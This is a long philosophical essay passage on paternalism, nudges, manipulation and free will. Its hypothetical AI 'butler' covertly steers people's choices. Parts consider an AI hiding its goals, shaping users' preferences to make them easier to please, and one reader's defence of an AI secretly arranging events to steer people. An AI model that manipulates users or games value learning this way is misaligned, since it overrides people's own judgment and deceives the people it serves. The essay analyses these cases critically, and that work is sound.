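So far we have assumed that the guide knows what is best. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in "The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism" (2009) that real planners don't. They adapt Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners cannot run an economy because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. To correct someone's weakness for sweets, a planner has to know what the person really prefers, how strong the weakness is and what she already does about it. A man who keeps no ice cream at home because he knows he overeats has solved his own problem, and a tax on ice cream may leave him eating less than he would want even on reflection. Biases can also cancel out. If impatience makes someone save less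 and an excessive fear of poverty in old age makes her save more, curing only the fear would make her save too little.

A system that knew each person as well as Armstrong's butler knows Petrov would avoid much of this objection, because it would know about the empty freezer. Existing systems know far less. But even the butler would face part of the problem. In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), Rizzo and Whitman question whether people have a consistent set of true preferences beneath their mistakes. If a woman wants both to lose weight and to enjoy her dinners, and has never settled which matters more, no amount of data will show which she truly prefers, because she doesn't yet have a preference between them.

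A guide may also know what is best for someone and want something else. Conly observes that officials share everyone's biases but judge better when they are not the ones facing the temptation. That is a good reply to the charge that officials are irrational, but it doesn't address the charge that they are self-interested. Michael Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* separates knowledge from motives with the case of a doctor who recommends a medicine to her patient. He then reads an email on her screen in which she admits to a vendetta against him. She recommended the medicine because it would harm him, and she thinks another is best. If he still trusts her expertise, he should take the other one, because he needs her judgment about the medicines, whatever she wishes for him.

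The patient finds this out only because he sees the email. Someone who relies on a much more capable system might never find out, since a long record of good advice is evidence of the system's knowledge but not of its future goals. Koralus thinks personalization makes this worse. Everyone in a cafeteria can see where the fruit is, but if one shopper gets a warning about sugar and her neighbour does not, they have no shared experience to object to. He also asks who would pay for an agent that confronted them with gruesome warnings they disliked. He argues that personalized versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the system.

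### Preferences that the guide has formed

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is hard to apply when the nudge also affects how people judge. Suppose a warm greeting from the butler leads a woman to take a job at a hospital, and a year later she has friends there and is glad she took it. A curt greeting would have led her to a job at a bank, and she would have been just as glad of that, so the butler can't use her later approval to decide which greeting is better for her.

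The savings plan described earlier has the same problem. Fewer employees opted out under the new default than opted in under the old one, so a planner who wants as few people as possible to depart from the default should enrol everyone. But the employees whose decision depended on the default accept whichever one the planner sets, so their behaviour is no evidence about which default is better for them.

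In "Better Off, as Judged by Themselves" (2018), Sunstein accepts that the test does not give a single answer if people would be content with either outcome, or if the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Planners may then have to study people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people pick when they choose actively. Those people's preferences were also shaped by outside influences, as everyone's are, but a preference is not suspect just because a school or a parent influenced it. The problem arises when a guide chooses which preferences people will have and then counts satisfying them as success, because it can always succeed by that measure.

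This is partly why Armstrong did not accept his reader's defence of benign manipulation. He replied that manipulation combines poorly with value learning, in which an AI works out what people want, often from how they behave. A system that can influence this behaviour could make people easier to please and take that as evidence that it was pleasing them. Koralus has a similar worry about relying on AI for most decisions. People discover some of their values while making decisions, so a system that helped with nearly everything could shape the standards they use to judge whether to keep using it.

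The objection is weak when one option is better by almost any standard. A smoker who quits because of a nudge, and is later glad that he can climb the stairs, has not been tricked into valuing his health. The objection is stronger when each option would change a person's tastes in a different way, as careers, marriages and religions can. And if the woman would be equally happy at the hospital and the bank, the butler cannot justify either greeting by its results for her, so if it steers her, it must have some other reason.

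### Judgment that goes unused

Mill thought that judgment weakens without use. Conly considers the modern version of this worry, that paternalism turns adults into children. She replies, following Aristotle, that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance. She also thinks that guidance lets people save their effort for the decisions they care about. For example, she wants to be healthy but does not want to research every food additive herself.

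Leaving the additives to an expert does seem harmless. The point from Aristotle is less convincing, because guidance teaches people only if they get to see what makes a decision good. An apprentice who watches a carpenter reject a warped board learns something about wood, but a customer who never sees the board does not. Similarly, a ban on cigarettes gives people no practice in resisting them.

Koralus worries more about whether people can adapt when their circumstances change. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could count on a pension that required almost no decisions, so it made sense to take what they were given without thinking. Then pensions changed, and the same habit left people without savings. Automatic enrolment protects people who have this habit but gives them no reason to lose it. Koralus imagines that privately owned AI companies might one day absorb most of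 the economy, which could ruin the index funds that these plans commonly invest in. He does not predict this, but he argues that people who have never thought about their savings would be badly placed to respond.

Koralus proposes that AI should ask questions instead of nudging. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has considered the important questions about a subject but does not try to win her over to his view. He thinks people reason in order to reach judgments that would survive further relevant questions, a state he calls "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. If a question helps someone reach this state, the resulting change of mind is her own, no matter who asked it.

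He contrasts this with a food delivery app. A man in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would choose the same meal if he thought about it longer. Then the app shows him what is most popular in his area, and he orders that instead because he is afraid of missing out, a reason he would reject on reflection. The app removed none of his options, but it moved him away from a judgment he could have defended.

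Koralus acknowledges that questions can also manipulate people, so he requires the system itself to seek the truth and to aim at helping the user reach a stable judgment. These requirements may not prevent steering if the system can predict the user's answers. Suppose a woman will choose the hospital job if the system first asks whom she would learn from, and the bank job if it first asks about the commute. Both questions are fair, and she might stand by either decision after every further question she could consider. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views influence which questions he raises, but a tutor does not know what the student will conclude. A system that can predict her decision is choosing her job when it chooses the question, unless it picks questions on some basis other than where they lead. Asking questions would keep her using her judgment, which a well-chosen greeting would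 not do, but it would not by itself prevent steering.

### Agreeing to it in advance

A woman who wants to stop smoking might tell her butler to greet her in whatever way will keep her from smoking. She has chosen the goal and the guide, and she can dismiss the guide. Her position differs greatly from that of Conly's smokers, who would have no say beyond their votes, and from that of Petrov, who never agreed to anything.

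Her consent gives the butler no new ability to predict her and does not show her its motives. It does more to address the circularity, because before the steering began she set a standard that the butler can be held to. But this works only if the butler did not steer her into consenting. A butler that could predict her well enough could raise the matter when she was most likely to agree.

The conditions of her consent matter in other ways too. Scanlon's later essay *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* opens with someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a page of terms he has no time to read. His choice hardly shows that he would accept whatever the terms contain. In the earlier lectures, Scanlon argues that choosing an outcome can leave a person with no reasonable complaint about it, but only if the background conditions were good enough. For the woman with the butler,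 these would presumably include knowing what it can do, having time to think, and being able to change her mind.

Letting her change her mind conflicts with the purpose of the arrangement, which is to hold her to her decision when she no longer wants to keep it. Ulysses had an easy case because he knew the sirens would change his mind only temporarily. Derek Parfit describes a harder one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks. She may feel that she still owes her loyalty to the young man, but the older one disagrees with his younger self and isn't just feeling a passing craving. A butler might predict this disagreement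 decades ahead and still not know which of them to obey.

Someone can also consent to a life that she no longer runs. Garnett discusses a wife who treats her husband's wishes as reasons in themselves, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he wants. Garnett argues that she may have chosen this life autonomously but has less autonomy within it. The woman who is giving up smoking is different, because the butler is helping her pursue her own goal. If she told it to choose her goals as well, she would be much closer to the wife's position.

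People could also agree on methods instead of results. Another of Armstrong's readers imagined a Petrov who thinks he is a nihilist and would like as many people as possible to die. A clairvoyant who suspects that Petrov is wrong about his own values agrees with him on fair rules for discussing them. The clairvoyant may ask how Petrov feels about imaginary cases but may not shame him with insults. The clairvoyant keeps to these rules and persuades him. The agreement doesn't bind anyone's later self, since Petrov can remain unconvinced. In another version, he remains unconvinced, the clairvoyant respects his decision, and there is a nuclear war. Someone who values choice only for its results would have served Petrov the porridge to prevent the war.

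## Whether the value of self-determination depends on free will

Someone could be untroubled by the butler's influence for a reason unrelated to its results. The woman who took the hospital job was always going to be influenced by something, such as her genes, her parents or how she had slept. If causes she never chose determine all her decisions, the butler's greeting only replaced one of them, and she seems to have lost nothing.

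Stated so generally, the argument would also excuse a poisoner on the grounds that his victim would have died of something anyway. Even if every choice has causes, it can matter which ones. A more careful version of the argument is that running one's own life is valuable only for people who have free will, and that nobody has it. Philosophers disagree about both claims. Sceptics deny that anyone has free will. Compatibilists think people can have it even if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens (determinism). Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, think that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false.

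### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. By true responsibility he means the kind that would have to exist for it even to make sense that someone could justly go to hell forever for what she did. People can have this idea of responsibility without believing in hell. He argues as follows:

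1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally, including what she wants and values.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for being like that, at least in the respects that matter.
3. To be truly responsible for being like that, she must have consciously chosen to be so, and succeeded in making herself so.
4. But she could make that choice only if she already had some principles to choose by, such as preferences or ideals.
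5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must be truly responsible for those principles, which means she must have chosen them by the light of still earlier ones.
6. The same is true of the earlier principles, and so on without end. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible.

Suppose the woman takes the hospital job because she cares more about helping people than about money. She may once have tried to become less greedy, but she tried because she already disliked greed. If we keep asking where such attitudes came from, we reach something she got from heredity or her upbringing. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but denies that this makes them ultimately responsible for how they turn out. Chance wouldn't make her responsible either, because she could take no credit for a random event in her brain.

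The second step, that responsibility requires self-creation, is the one to resist. People often blame a cruel man while knowing that he never chose to be cruel. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts this step. If so, Strawson cannot simply rely on common sense to defend it.

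Even if the regress argument succeeds, it does not show that the butler is harmless. Strawson concludes that "true self-determination" is impossible, but by this he means choosing one's own nature, along with the nature that made that choice, and so on without end. Running one's life by one's own choices and for one's own reasons requires much less. The first step of his argument assumes that people act for reasons that reflect what they are like, and a well-chosen greeting might interfere with that.

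Strawson describes a man who is about to spend his last ten-pound note on a cake when he meets a charity collector on the steps of the shop. It seems completely clear to the man that what he does next is up to him. Strawson thinks this feeling survives even in people who accept the regress, but that it is mistaken if it implies true responsibility. There is a difference, though, between giving the money out of concern for the hungry and giving it because the collector knew which tie to wear to make this man generous. The regress applies equally to both, so we can't use it to decide whether the difference matters.

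### What Pereboom thinks remains

Derk Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, is also a sceptic, but he says more about how people could live with the conclusion. He denies that people deserve blame or praise just because they knowingly did wrong or right, apart from any good that blaming or praising them might do. He argues that people can accept this and keep their sense of themselves as agents, their achievements and the meaning of their lives.

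If the past has already settled a decision, deliberating about it might seem pointless. Caruso (2014) notes that Pereboom's book offers a new account of deliberation to address this worry. Roughly, to deliberate, someone choosing between two jobs must be unsure which she will take and must believe that her conclusion about which is better will affect what she does. Both conditions can hold in a deterministic world, even if the butler knows what she will decide, because she herself doesn't know, and she would have taken the bank job if she had concluded that it was better. So a sceptic can explain why it makes sense for her to deliberate, but needs something else to explain what is wrong with steering her.

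Pereboom's view of achievement is more useful here. On his view, a teacher who hopes her pupils will learn to think for themselves, and works until they do, has achieved something even if she deserves no praise. The result is her achievement only if her efforts brought it about. A sceptic can therefore care whether the woman took the job because of her own reasons or because of a greeting, much as Enoch cares whether an archer hit the target by skill or with help from a gust of wind. But the sceptic has to give up the claim that the woman deserves credit for deciding well.

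He can also object to what the butler's makers have done. Pereboom defends a forward-looking kind of responsibility, in which blame is meant to improve people's future conduct and relationships. On this view, it makes sense to demand that the makers change the butler, but not to say that they deserve to suffer.

### What a caused choice can still have

Compatibilists try to explain what makes some caused choices free and others not. Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) looks at how a person's desires relate to each other. It describes two addicts who crave a drug and take it. One hates his craving and wants a different desire to move him. The other has never considered which of his desires he would like to act on. Frankfurt calls the second man a "wanton", and thinks that caring about which desires one acts on is part of what distinguishes persons from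 other creatures.

Frankfurt defines a second-order volition as a person's desire that a particular desire move them to act. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor, for example, might want to feel a craving for drugs in order to understand his patients, but not want the craving to make him take any. On Frankfurt's account, people have free will when they are free to have the will they want. An unwilling addict lacks this freedom because he takes the drug whatever he wants his will to be.

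This gives the woman with the butler something to lose even if determinism is true. If she wants her concern for patients to decide her career, and a curt greeting makes her choose the bank for the money, the greeting has moved her away from the will she wants. If a warm greeting makes her choose the hospital, her desires are in harmony. But Frankfurt says that a person can feel a lack of freedom when they realize that such harmony is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". She might feel that lack more keenly if the harmony was the butler's doing.

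Pomona College teaching notes on Frankfurt's paper raise the question of whether it matters how the harmony comes about, since a person's upbringing could have produced it. *It's Easy Being Free* raises a related difficulty. A person whose desires conflict could resolve the conflict by changing the higher desire instead of the lower one. A smoker who hates smoking could give up cigarettes or stop minding that he smokes. A butler that aimed to bring him into harmony with himself could steer him to either outcome, and that aim alone would give it no reason to prefer that he quit.

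John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza focus instead on the process that produces a decision. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, uses a type of example that Frankfurt invented. Jones is in a voting booth, deciding between Gore and Bush. Unknown to him, a neurosurgeon has put a device in his brain that would make him vote for Gore if it detected that he was about to choose Bush. Jones thinks it over and chooses Gore, so the device does nothing. Fischer holds that Jones is responsible for his vote even though he could not have voted otherwise.

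Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have shown the brain pattern that would have triggered the device, in which case he would not have been responsible for the vote. One of them, Keith Wyma, recalls his first bicycle ride without training wheels, when his father ran alongside, ready to catch him. Wyma thinks the triumph was his because he could have wobbled and didn't, while Fischer thinks it was his because of how he pedalled and balanced. An involuntary brain pattern seems too slight to determine whether someone is responsible.

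In the earlier example, Beth faced someone who had more greetings ready in case the first one failed. If Fischer is right, the unused greetings don't reduce her responsibility, because they had no effect. But the warm greeting did have an effect, so his example doesn't settle whether it reduces her responsibility.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza say that a person guides an action when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. In the version they settle on, the mechanism must recognize an intelligible range of reasons for acting differently, some of them moral, and be able to act on at least some of those reasons.

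Petrov's silence came from a process that responds to reasons if, after eating the porridge, he would still have reported the missiles had ground radar confirmed them. It did not come from such a process if the porridge made him so placid that he would have kept quiet whatever the radar showed. But he could pass this test even if the porridge made the difference in the case he actually faced, because a small influence can decide a close call without stopping a person from responding to reasons. The test will therefore miss much of the steering that a good predictor could do.

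Fischer accepts something close to this about much more drastic interference. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) says that even a murderer whom neurologists have significantly manipulated can be morally responsible, though he may not be to blame. For Fischer, responsibility depends on what people do with what they are given, even if they had no part in making it. This is a reasonable view of responsibility, but the woman with the butler wants to know whether someone has been steering her choices.

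Fischer also thinks acting freely is valuable because it is a form of self-expression. Suppose a sculptor makes a statue, and a friend would have made an identical one if he had not. The sculptor makes no difference to what kind of statue exists, but he expresses himself by making it. Fischer thinks people who act freely similarly write part of the story of their lives, in which earlier events get some of their meaning from later ones. Ten bad years of marriage mean something different if the couple learn from them and become happy together than if they divorce. However, he grants that people who are coerced or manipulated also write a life story. This kind of self-expression therefore does not explain what people lose when they are steered.

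Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) is about which kinds of free will are worth wanting. Dennett thinks much of the fear of determinism comes from imagining it as a jailer or a puppeteer. He says that to control something is to be able to drive it into whichever of its normal states one wants. The past wants nothing, so it controls nobody, even if it causes everything. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the butler's influence because her choices have causes anyway, since the butler, unlike the past, wants something.

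Dennett also retells a story about a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and checks again. She reportedly did this forty times. Even if determinism is true, people differ from the wasp because they usually notice when someone keeps interfering with them in the same way. But a system that knew a person's habits well enough could look for interference that the person wouldn't notice. A compatibilist can value being harder to steer than the wasp, whether or not the past fixes people's choices.

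### Being the source of one's purposes

The libertarian Robert Kane defines free will as the power to be the ultimate source of one's own purposes. He thinks people exercise it mainly in hard choices. In one of his examples, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. She is trying to do each, and nothing settles beforehand which effort will succeed. Either way, she acts for her own reasons, and choices like this form the character behind her later, easier decisions.

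Strawson objects that she seems merely lucky if she helps. Kane has replied with the case of an angry husband who brings his arm down on a glass table. Whether the glass breaks may be a matter of chance, but if it does, he can't deny responsibility by pointing out that it might not have. This shows that chance need not cancel responsibility, but not that chance adds any, which is what Strawson doubts.

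Strawson also points out that nobody can prove determinism false, so on Kane's view nobody can know whether anyone is responsible. If self-determination had value only if determinism were false, we could not know whether the butler's greeting had taken anything from the woman until we knew whether determinism was false. Even a libertarian therefore has good reason to say that some of the value of self-determination does not depend on this.

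In *God, Suffering, and the Value of Free Will*, Laura Ekstrom asks how much libertarian freedom is worth. Religious thinkers often say that God permits suffering because free will is so valuable. Ekstrom considers what people would lose if they had only the freedoms that compatibilists describe. Byerly (2023), reviewing the book, lists candidates including love, meaning, truly good acts, moral responsibility and an accurate sense of oneself. Ekstrom thinks that only the last two plausibly require libertarian freedom, and that they do not justify the world's suffering. In her view, God should prefer a world with compatibilist freedom and without our world's evils to the one we have.

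Byerly suggests that Ekstrom may have missed some goods, such as making a difference to a future that is really open, or God's trusting people who could let him down. *Does the Argument From Evil Make Theistic Belief Irrational* (Wiertz, 2024) also defends the value of libertarian freedom for what it makes possible. But even if Ekstrom is right, her verdict would not justify the butler's conduct, because something can be very valuable without being worth all the suffering in history. She also allows that the compatibilist freedoms may be valuable, so a greeting that interfered with them could still damage something valuable.

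If libertarians are right that nothing determines a free decision, the butler cannot guarantee what someone will choose, but it can still change the odds. Suppose a woman has an even chance of choosing the hospital after a curt greeting and an 80 percent chance after a warm one. If she is greeted warmly and chooses the hospital, she could still have chosen the bank, and there may be no fact about what she would have done after a curt greeting. So nobody can say that the butler made this decision for her. But if it did the same with twenty decisions, we would expect sixteen to go its way instead of ten. Like a casino that cheats every gambler by weighting its dice, the butler would be interfering with all twenty decisions, even though any one of them might have gone the same way without it.

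A libertarian can say that her life is now shaped more by the butler's purposes and less by her own. But indeterminism does not explain why that is bad, because a sunny morning could have changed the odds of her choices just as much. Like the others, the libertarian needs to explain why it matters that the butler changed them.

### Being predicted and being altered

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory and AI, thinks a superintelligent system raises the same puzzle as the laws of physics. In *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, he argues that simulating someone's decision does not make it any less hers. He compares the simulation to machine code produced from a program that people can read. The machine code may look nothing like the program, but the program's meaning still determines what the computer does. Similarly, if a simulation correctly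 shows the woman taking the hospital job, that is because she would decide to take it.

Nesov also imagines a system that shows someone a formal proof of what she will do. She can decide to do something else, in which case the proof was never correct. Such proofs determine a person's decisions only if she defers to them.

His readers replied that a system could start from a target decision and work backwards to the words that would lead her to it, so it would not need to show her anything. One reader observed that a cook who lights the gas under a kettle controls whether the water boils without controlling any individual molecule. Another agreed that the decision would formally remain his, but said he would not get what he wants from free will if the system's control over his circumstances never failed.

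Nesov answered that a person can make decisions only while she still exists as herself, and that overpowering manipulation is a way of destroying or replacing her. On this view, the danger is being altered rather than predicted. In a follow-up a year later, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, he proposed considering all the lives a person might lead under different influences, except those in which something rewrites her brain. Her decisions across the remaining lives could show which decisions are legitimately hers.

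He is right that prediction alone takes nothing from her, and a system that rewrote her brain would plainly wrong her more than one that greeted her warmly. But the butler's greeting changes what she chooses, while leaving her the same person the next morning. Nesov would count as legitimate some lives in which she works at the hospital and others in which she works at the bank, and the butler has picked which one she will live.

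One of Nesov's readers saw nothing wrong with this kind of help. The reader imagined a system making a self-driving car bump into a woman's car to find her the best spouse, at a time when both drivers are ready to meet someone new. The reader considered this a fancier version of a friend seating two guests together at dinner. If the same collision had happened by accident, the couple would have had the same conversation and married for the same reasons. Anyone who thinks the system made their choice less free must therefore explain why the system's purpose matters.

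## Whether being steered on purpose makes a choice less free

Suppose the kitchen at Petrov's base had run out of eggs, so he ate porridge, and this led him to keep quiet about the missiles later. Hardly anyone would say that the shortage made his decision less free. But if a cook had hidden the eggs because he knew the porridge would have this effect, many people would say the decision was less free, even though Petrov ate the same food and had the same thoughts.

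Anyone who makes both judgments needs to find a difference that matters. Some philosophers argue that there isn't one. In what is called a manipulation argument, they describe a person steered so thoroughly that he seems not to be free, claim that ordinary causes are no different, and conclude that nobody is free if determinism is true. The argument matters even to people who don't care about determinism, because anyone who answers it has to take a position on the cook.

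### Professor Plum's selfishness

The best-known manipulation argument is Pereboom's. It concerns a Professor Plum, who kills a Ms. White for selfish reasons. Plum always meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He has no irresistible desires, he endorses the desire he acts on, and he can respond to reasons, including moral ones. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, and McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, describe four versions of the story, which differ in how Plum came to reason so selfishly:

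1. Just before Plum thinks about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that stimulates his brain from a distance. They know this will make his reasoning selfish enough for him to decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him from the start to weigh reasons in an often selfish way. They can't control him afterwards, but in his circumstances the programming leads inevitably to the murder.
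3. Plum is an ordinary human being. His family and community trained him to be just as selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and he turned out just as selfish.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, and that no two neighbouring versions differ in a way that matters to responsibility. It follows that he isn't responsible in any of them. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that, in all four, factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. If determinism is true, the same holds for everyone.

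The button resembles the porridge more than it might seem to. In both cases, someone who knows how a man will reason after a small intervention makes it shortly before he has to decide, and the man then does the reasoning himself. (In an older version, the neuroscientists produced each of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Several critics objected that he was then hardly acting at all.)

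Someone who thinks the cook's purpose matters will find the step from the programming to the upbringing the weakest. The neuroscientists planned what Plum would do, whereas his parents and neighbours at most wanted him to be selfish. Pereboom has tried to answer this objection with a version in which a machine that nobody designed does what the neuroscientists did. He thinks Plum still isn't responsible. If he is right, Plum's lack of responsibility never depended on the neuroscientists' purpose. But then it is harder to explain why a shortage of eggs doesn't make a choice less free.

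### A goddess who plans one act

Alfred Mele's zygote argument doesn't need any brain technology. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, so she can work out which fertilized egg, or zygote, would grow into a man who would bring the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up normally, and thirty years later he does what Diana planned. The argument is short:

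1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom is concerned, this way of coming into existence is no different from how any normal human zygote comes about in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore, determinism rules out free will.

Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, objects that the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises. The premises imply only that nobody is free in a deterministic world, while the conclusion adds that determinism is the reason. If Strawson's regress is sound, for example, nobody is free in any world, and determinism is not the reason. This is a real flaw in the argument as stated, but it doesn't help settle whether Diana made Ernie less free, because that depends on the premises.

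In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intentions are irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it. That seems right, but John and Mary can only hope that he will do it. Unlike Diana, they can't choose a child who will carry out their plan. The example shows that intending someone's act does not by itself make him less free, but it leaves open whether he is less free when the person who intends the act can also ensure that he does it.

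### Accepting that the steered person is free

A hard-line reply to these arguments denies that the steered person lacks freedom. McKenna defends a cautious version by going through Pereboom's cases in reverse. In the last case, Plum is an ordinary man who can feel remorse, gratitude and pride. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about determinism should leave open whether he is responsible. If the differences between the cases don't matter, as Pereboom insists, she should also leave it open when the neuroscientists press the button. McKenna wants only to cast doubt on Pereboom's premise that Plum isn't responsible, not to prove that he is.

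Pereboom replies that an undecided person should let clear cases guide her judgment of unclear ones. She isn't sure whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, but she can see that the Plum controlled by a button isn't, and this should lead her to judge the ordinary Plum the same way. McKenna concedes that it should move her somewhat toward that conclusion, but thinks that considering real lives should move her back. He describes Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during the brutal early days of chemotherapy and learned from it that life should not be wasted. Ann didn't choose this influence, yet she regards it as a source of her freedom. Other people change profoundly after a religious conversion or the birth of a child, and almost everyone still treats them as responsible. McKenna thinks our judgments about such people deserve more weight than our judgments about people controlled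 by a button. Pereboom grants that Ann's case counts against him.

But Ann's case is weak evidence about the cook because, as McKenna himself notes, nobody brought it about in order to shape her, as a manipulator would. If Ann learned that someone had arranged her childhood to give her exactly these values, she might feel quite differently, and the example can't show whether she would be right.

Mele has a closer comparison, which De Marco and Cyr (2024) discuss in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Carl has promised himself to give up snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him about one extra urge a day. He can always resist these urges, but he gives in about 5 percent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose in the usual way.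 The hard-line reply is easy to accept here, just as the woman who took the hospital job could not disown her decision because someone was nice to her at breakfast. However, Carl's manipulator fails about 95 percent of the time, while a butler that knew which greeting would work would hardly ever fail.

### Finding a difference in the steering

A soft-line reply accepts that the steered person is less free but denies that ordinary causes have the same effect. One common version considers what the steerer has done to the victim's mind. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, because the process behind his decision isn't his own, but can be responsible when they only designed him at the start. Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*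 (2025) argues that Plum doesn't even act intentionally when the neuroscientists control him directly. Neither view gives much reason to worry about a greeting, which leaves a person's mind working normally.

Soft-line replies also have a general weakness, since an opponent can usually construct a new victim who meets whatever condition the compatibilist says is missing. Ernie, for example, has a normal mind and upbringing. McKenna thinks this will happen so often that compatibilists would do better to take the hard line from the start.

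A different kind of soft-line reply focuses on the steerer. Robyn Repko Waller (2014) proposes that people deserve less praise or blame for an act if someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about. This would cover the greeting, but also far too much else. De Marco and Cyr point out that if a friend tells a cranky Carl to have a chocolate bar and he eats one, Waller's proposal implies that he is less to blame for that too. Waller can reply that the reduction may be tiny, but her condition doesn't explain why Diana reduces Ernie's responsibility so much more than the friend reduces Carl's.

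Gideon Yaffe (2003) suggests that being steered on purpose might make people less free because whoever is steering them would correct them if they began to change course. He compares two men who each grew up confined in a dark room and became docile. One has a captor who wants him never to threaten a certain monarch, while the other is there through misfortune. If the captive started to become rebellious, his captor would take steps to correct him. If the unlucky man did, no one would correct him, and he would turn out differently. Yaffe concludes that fewer lives are open to the captive.

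### The planner who would have tried something else

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) develop a similar idea using a theory of causation in which a cause is something one could change to change its effect. They judge how closely an earlier factor is tied to an action in two ways. First, they ask how well changes in the factor predict changes in the action while the circumstances stay the same. For example, a champion darts player's choice of target predicts where her dart will land much better than a beginner's does. Second, they ask whether the factor would still predict the action if the circumstances were different. Shooting someone in the leg may kill him if no doctor is nearby, but shooting him in the heart will kill him in a much wider range of circumstances.

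On their view, the causal source of an action is the earlier factor most strongly tied to it in these ways. People are responsible, or at least fully responsible, for an action only if its causal source is in their own minds.

Suppose Ernie has decided to steal something, as Diana planned, but just before he does it, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets about stealing and walks away, and his decision does not lead to a theft. But Diana would have foreseen the message and created a slightly different zygote, so that he would steal anyway. Her decision is therefore more firmly tied to the theft than his. An ordinary thief in a deterministic world also has a long chain of causes behind him, but nothing in his distant past would have changed to ensure that he stole.

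The account gives different verdicts on three mornings that look the same to Petrov:

- *The kitchen has run out of eggs.* Petrov might have reported the missiles after the same porridge if he had slept better or if the screen had looked different. The shortage would have done nothing to stop him. The source of his silence is his own judgment.
- *A butler serves porridge to keep him quiet and would have tried something else if porridge had been going to fail.* If a good night's sleep would have made Petrov more confident in the satellites, the butler would have served toast or mentioned his children. If it had wanted him to report the missiles, it would have given him eggs. The butler's aim predicts his silence better than his own judgment does, so the source lies in the butler.
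- *A butler serves porridge to keep him quiet but has no other plan.* It knows that porridge will work today. If he had slept better, porridge would have failed and he would have reported the missiles. The source is much more plausibly Petrov, even though the butler had the same purpose and served the same food.

On this account, a steerer's purpose matters because someone with a purpose and enough ways of achieving it can keep the outcome the same while everything else varies. John and Mary had the purpose but not the means. One reader of *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* had a similar thought about an AI that helps someone shop for shoes. If she would have ended up with blue shoes whatever she had wanted at first, the AI has probably manipulated her. Another reader pointed out that she would also end up with blue shoes if the shop really had no others. An outcome that never varies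 is therefore not enough to show manipulation, but Deery and Nahmias can add that someone must be adjusting their own actions to secure it.

This also bears on the steerer who had more greetings in reserve. Unlike the device in the brain of Fischer's voter, he has already intervened, and the greetings he didn't use show how firmly his aim controlled the result. It may still seem strange that unused greetings could make a woman less free, since two women could have exactly the same thoughts on the same day and differ only in what their butlers would have said next. The verdict is more plausible as a claim about who controlled the outcome. A chess player who has an answer to every possible reply controls the game more than one who has prepared for only one, even if both games go the same way, but it does not follow that the opponent thought less freely about her moves.

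### Lucky surgeons and mob bosses

Hannah Tierney and David Glick argue in *Desperately seeking sourcehood* that the two measures can conflict. In their example, as De Marco and Cyr report it, a mob boss orders a hitman to kill someone. The boss's order is more stably connected to the death, but the hitman's decisions better predict when and how it happens. Neither connection is stronger overall, so the account does not determine which of them is the source. The same could be true of the woman and her butler. The butler's aim may best explain why she works at a hospital, while her own decisions best explain which ward she chose and what she said at the interview. If we reply that each of them is the source of a different fact, we can no longer ask simply whether her choice was free.

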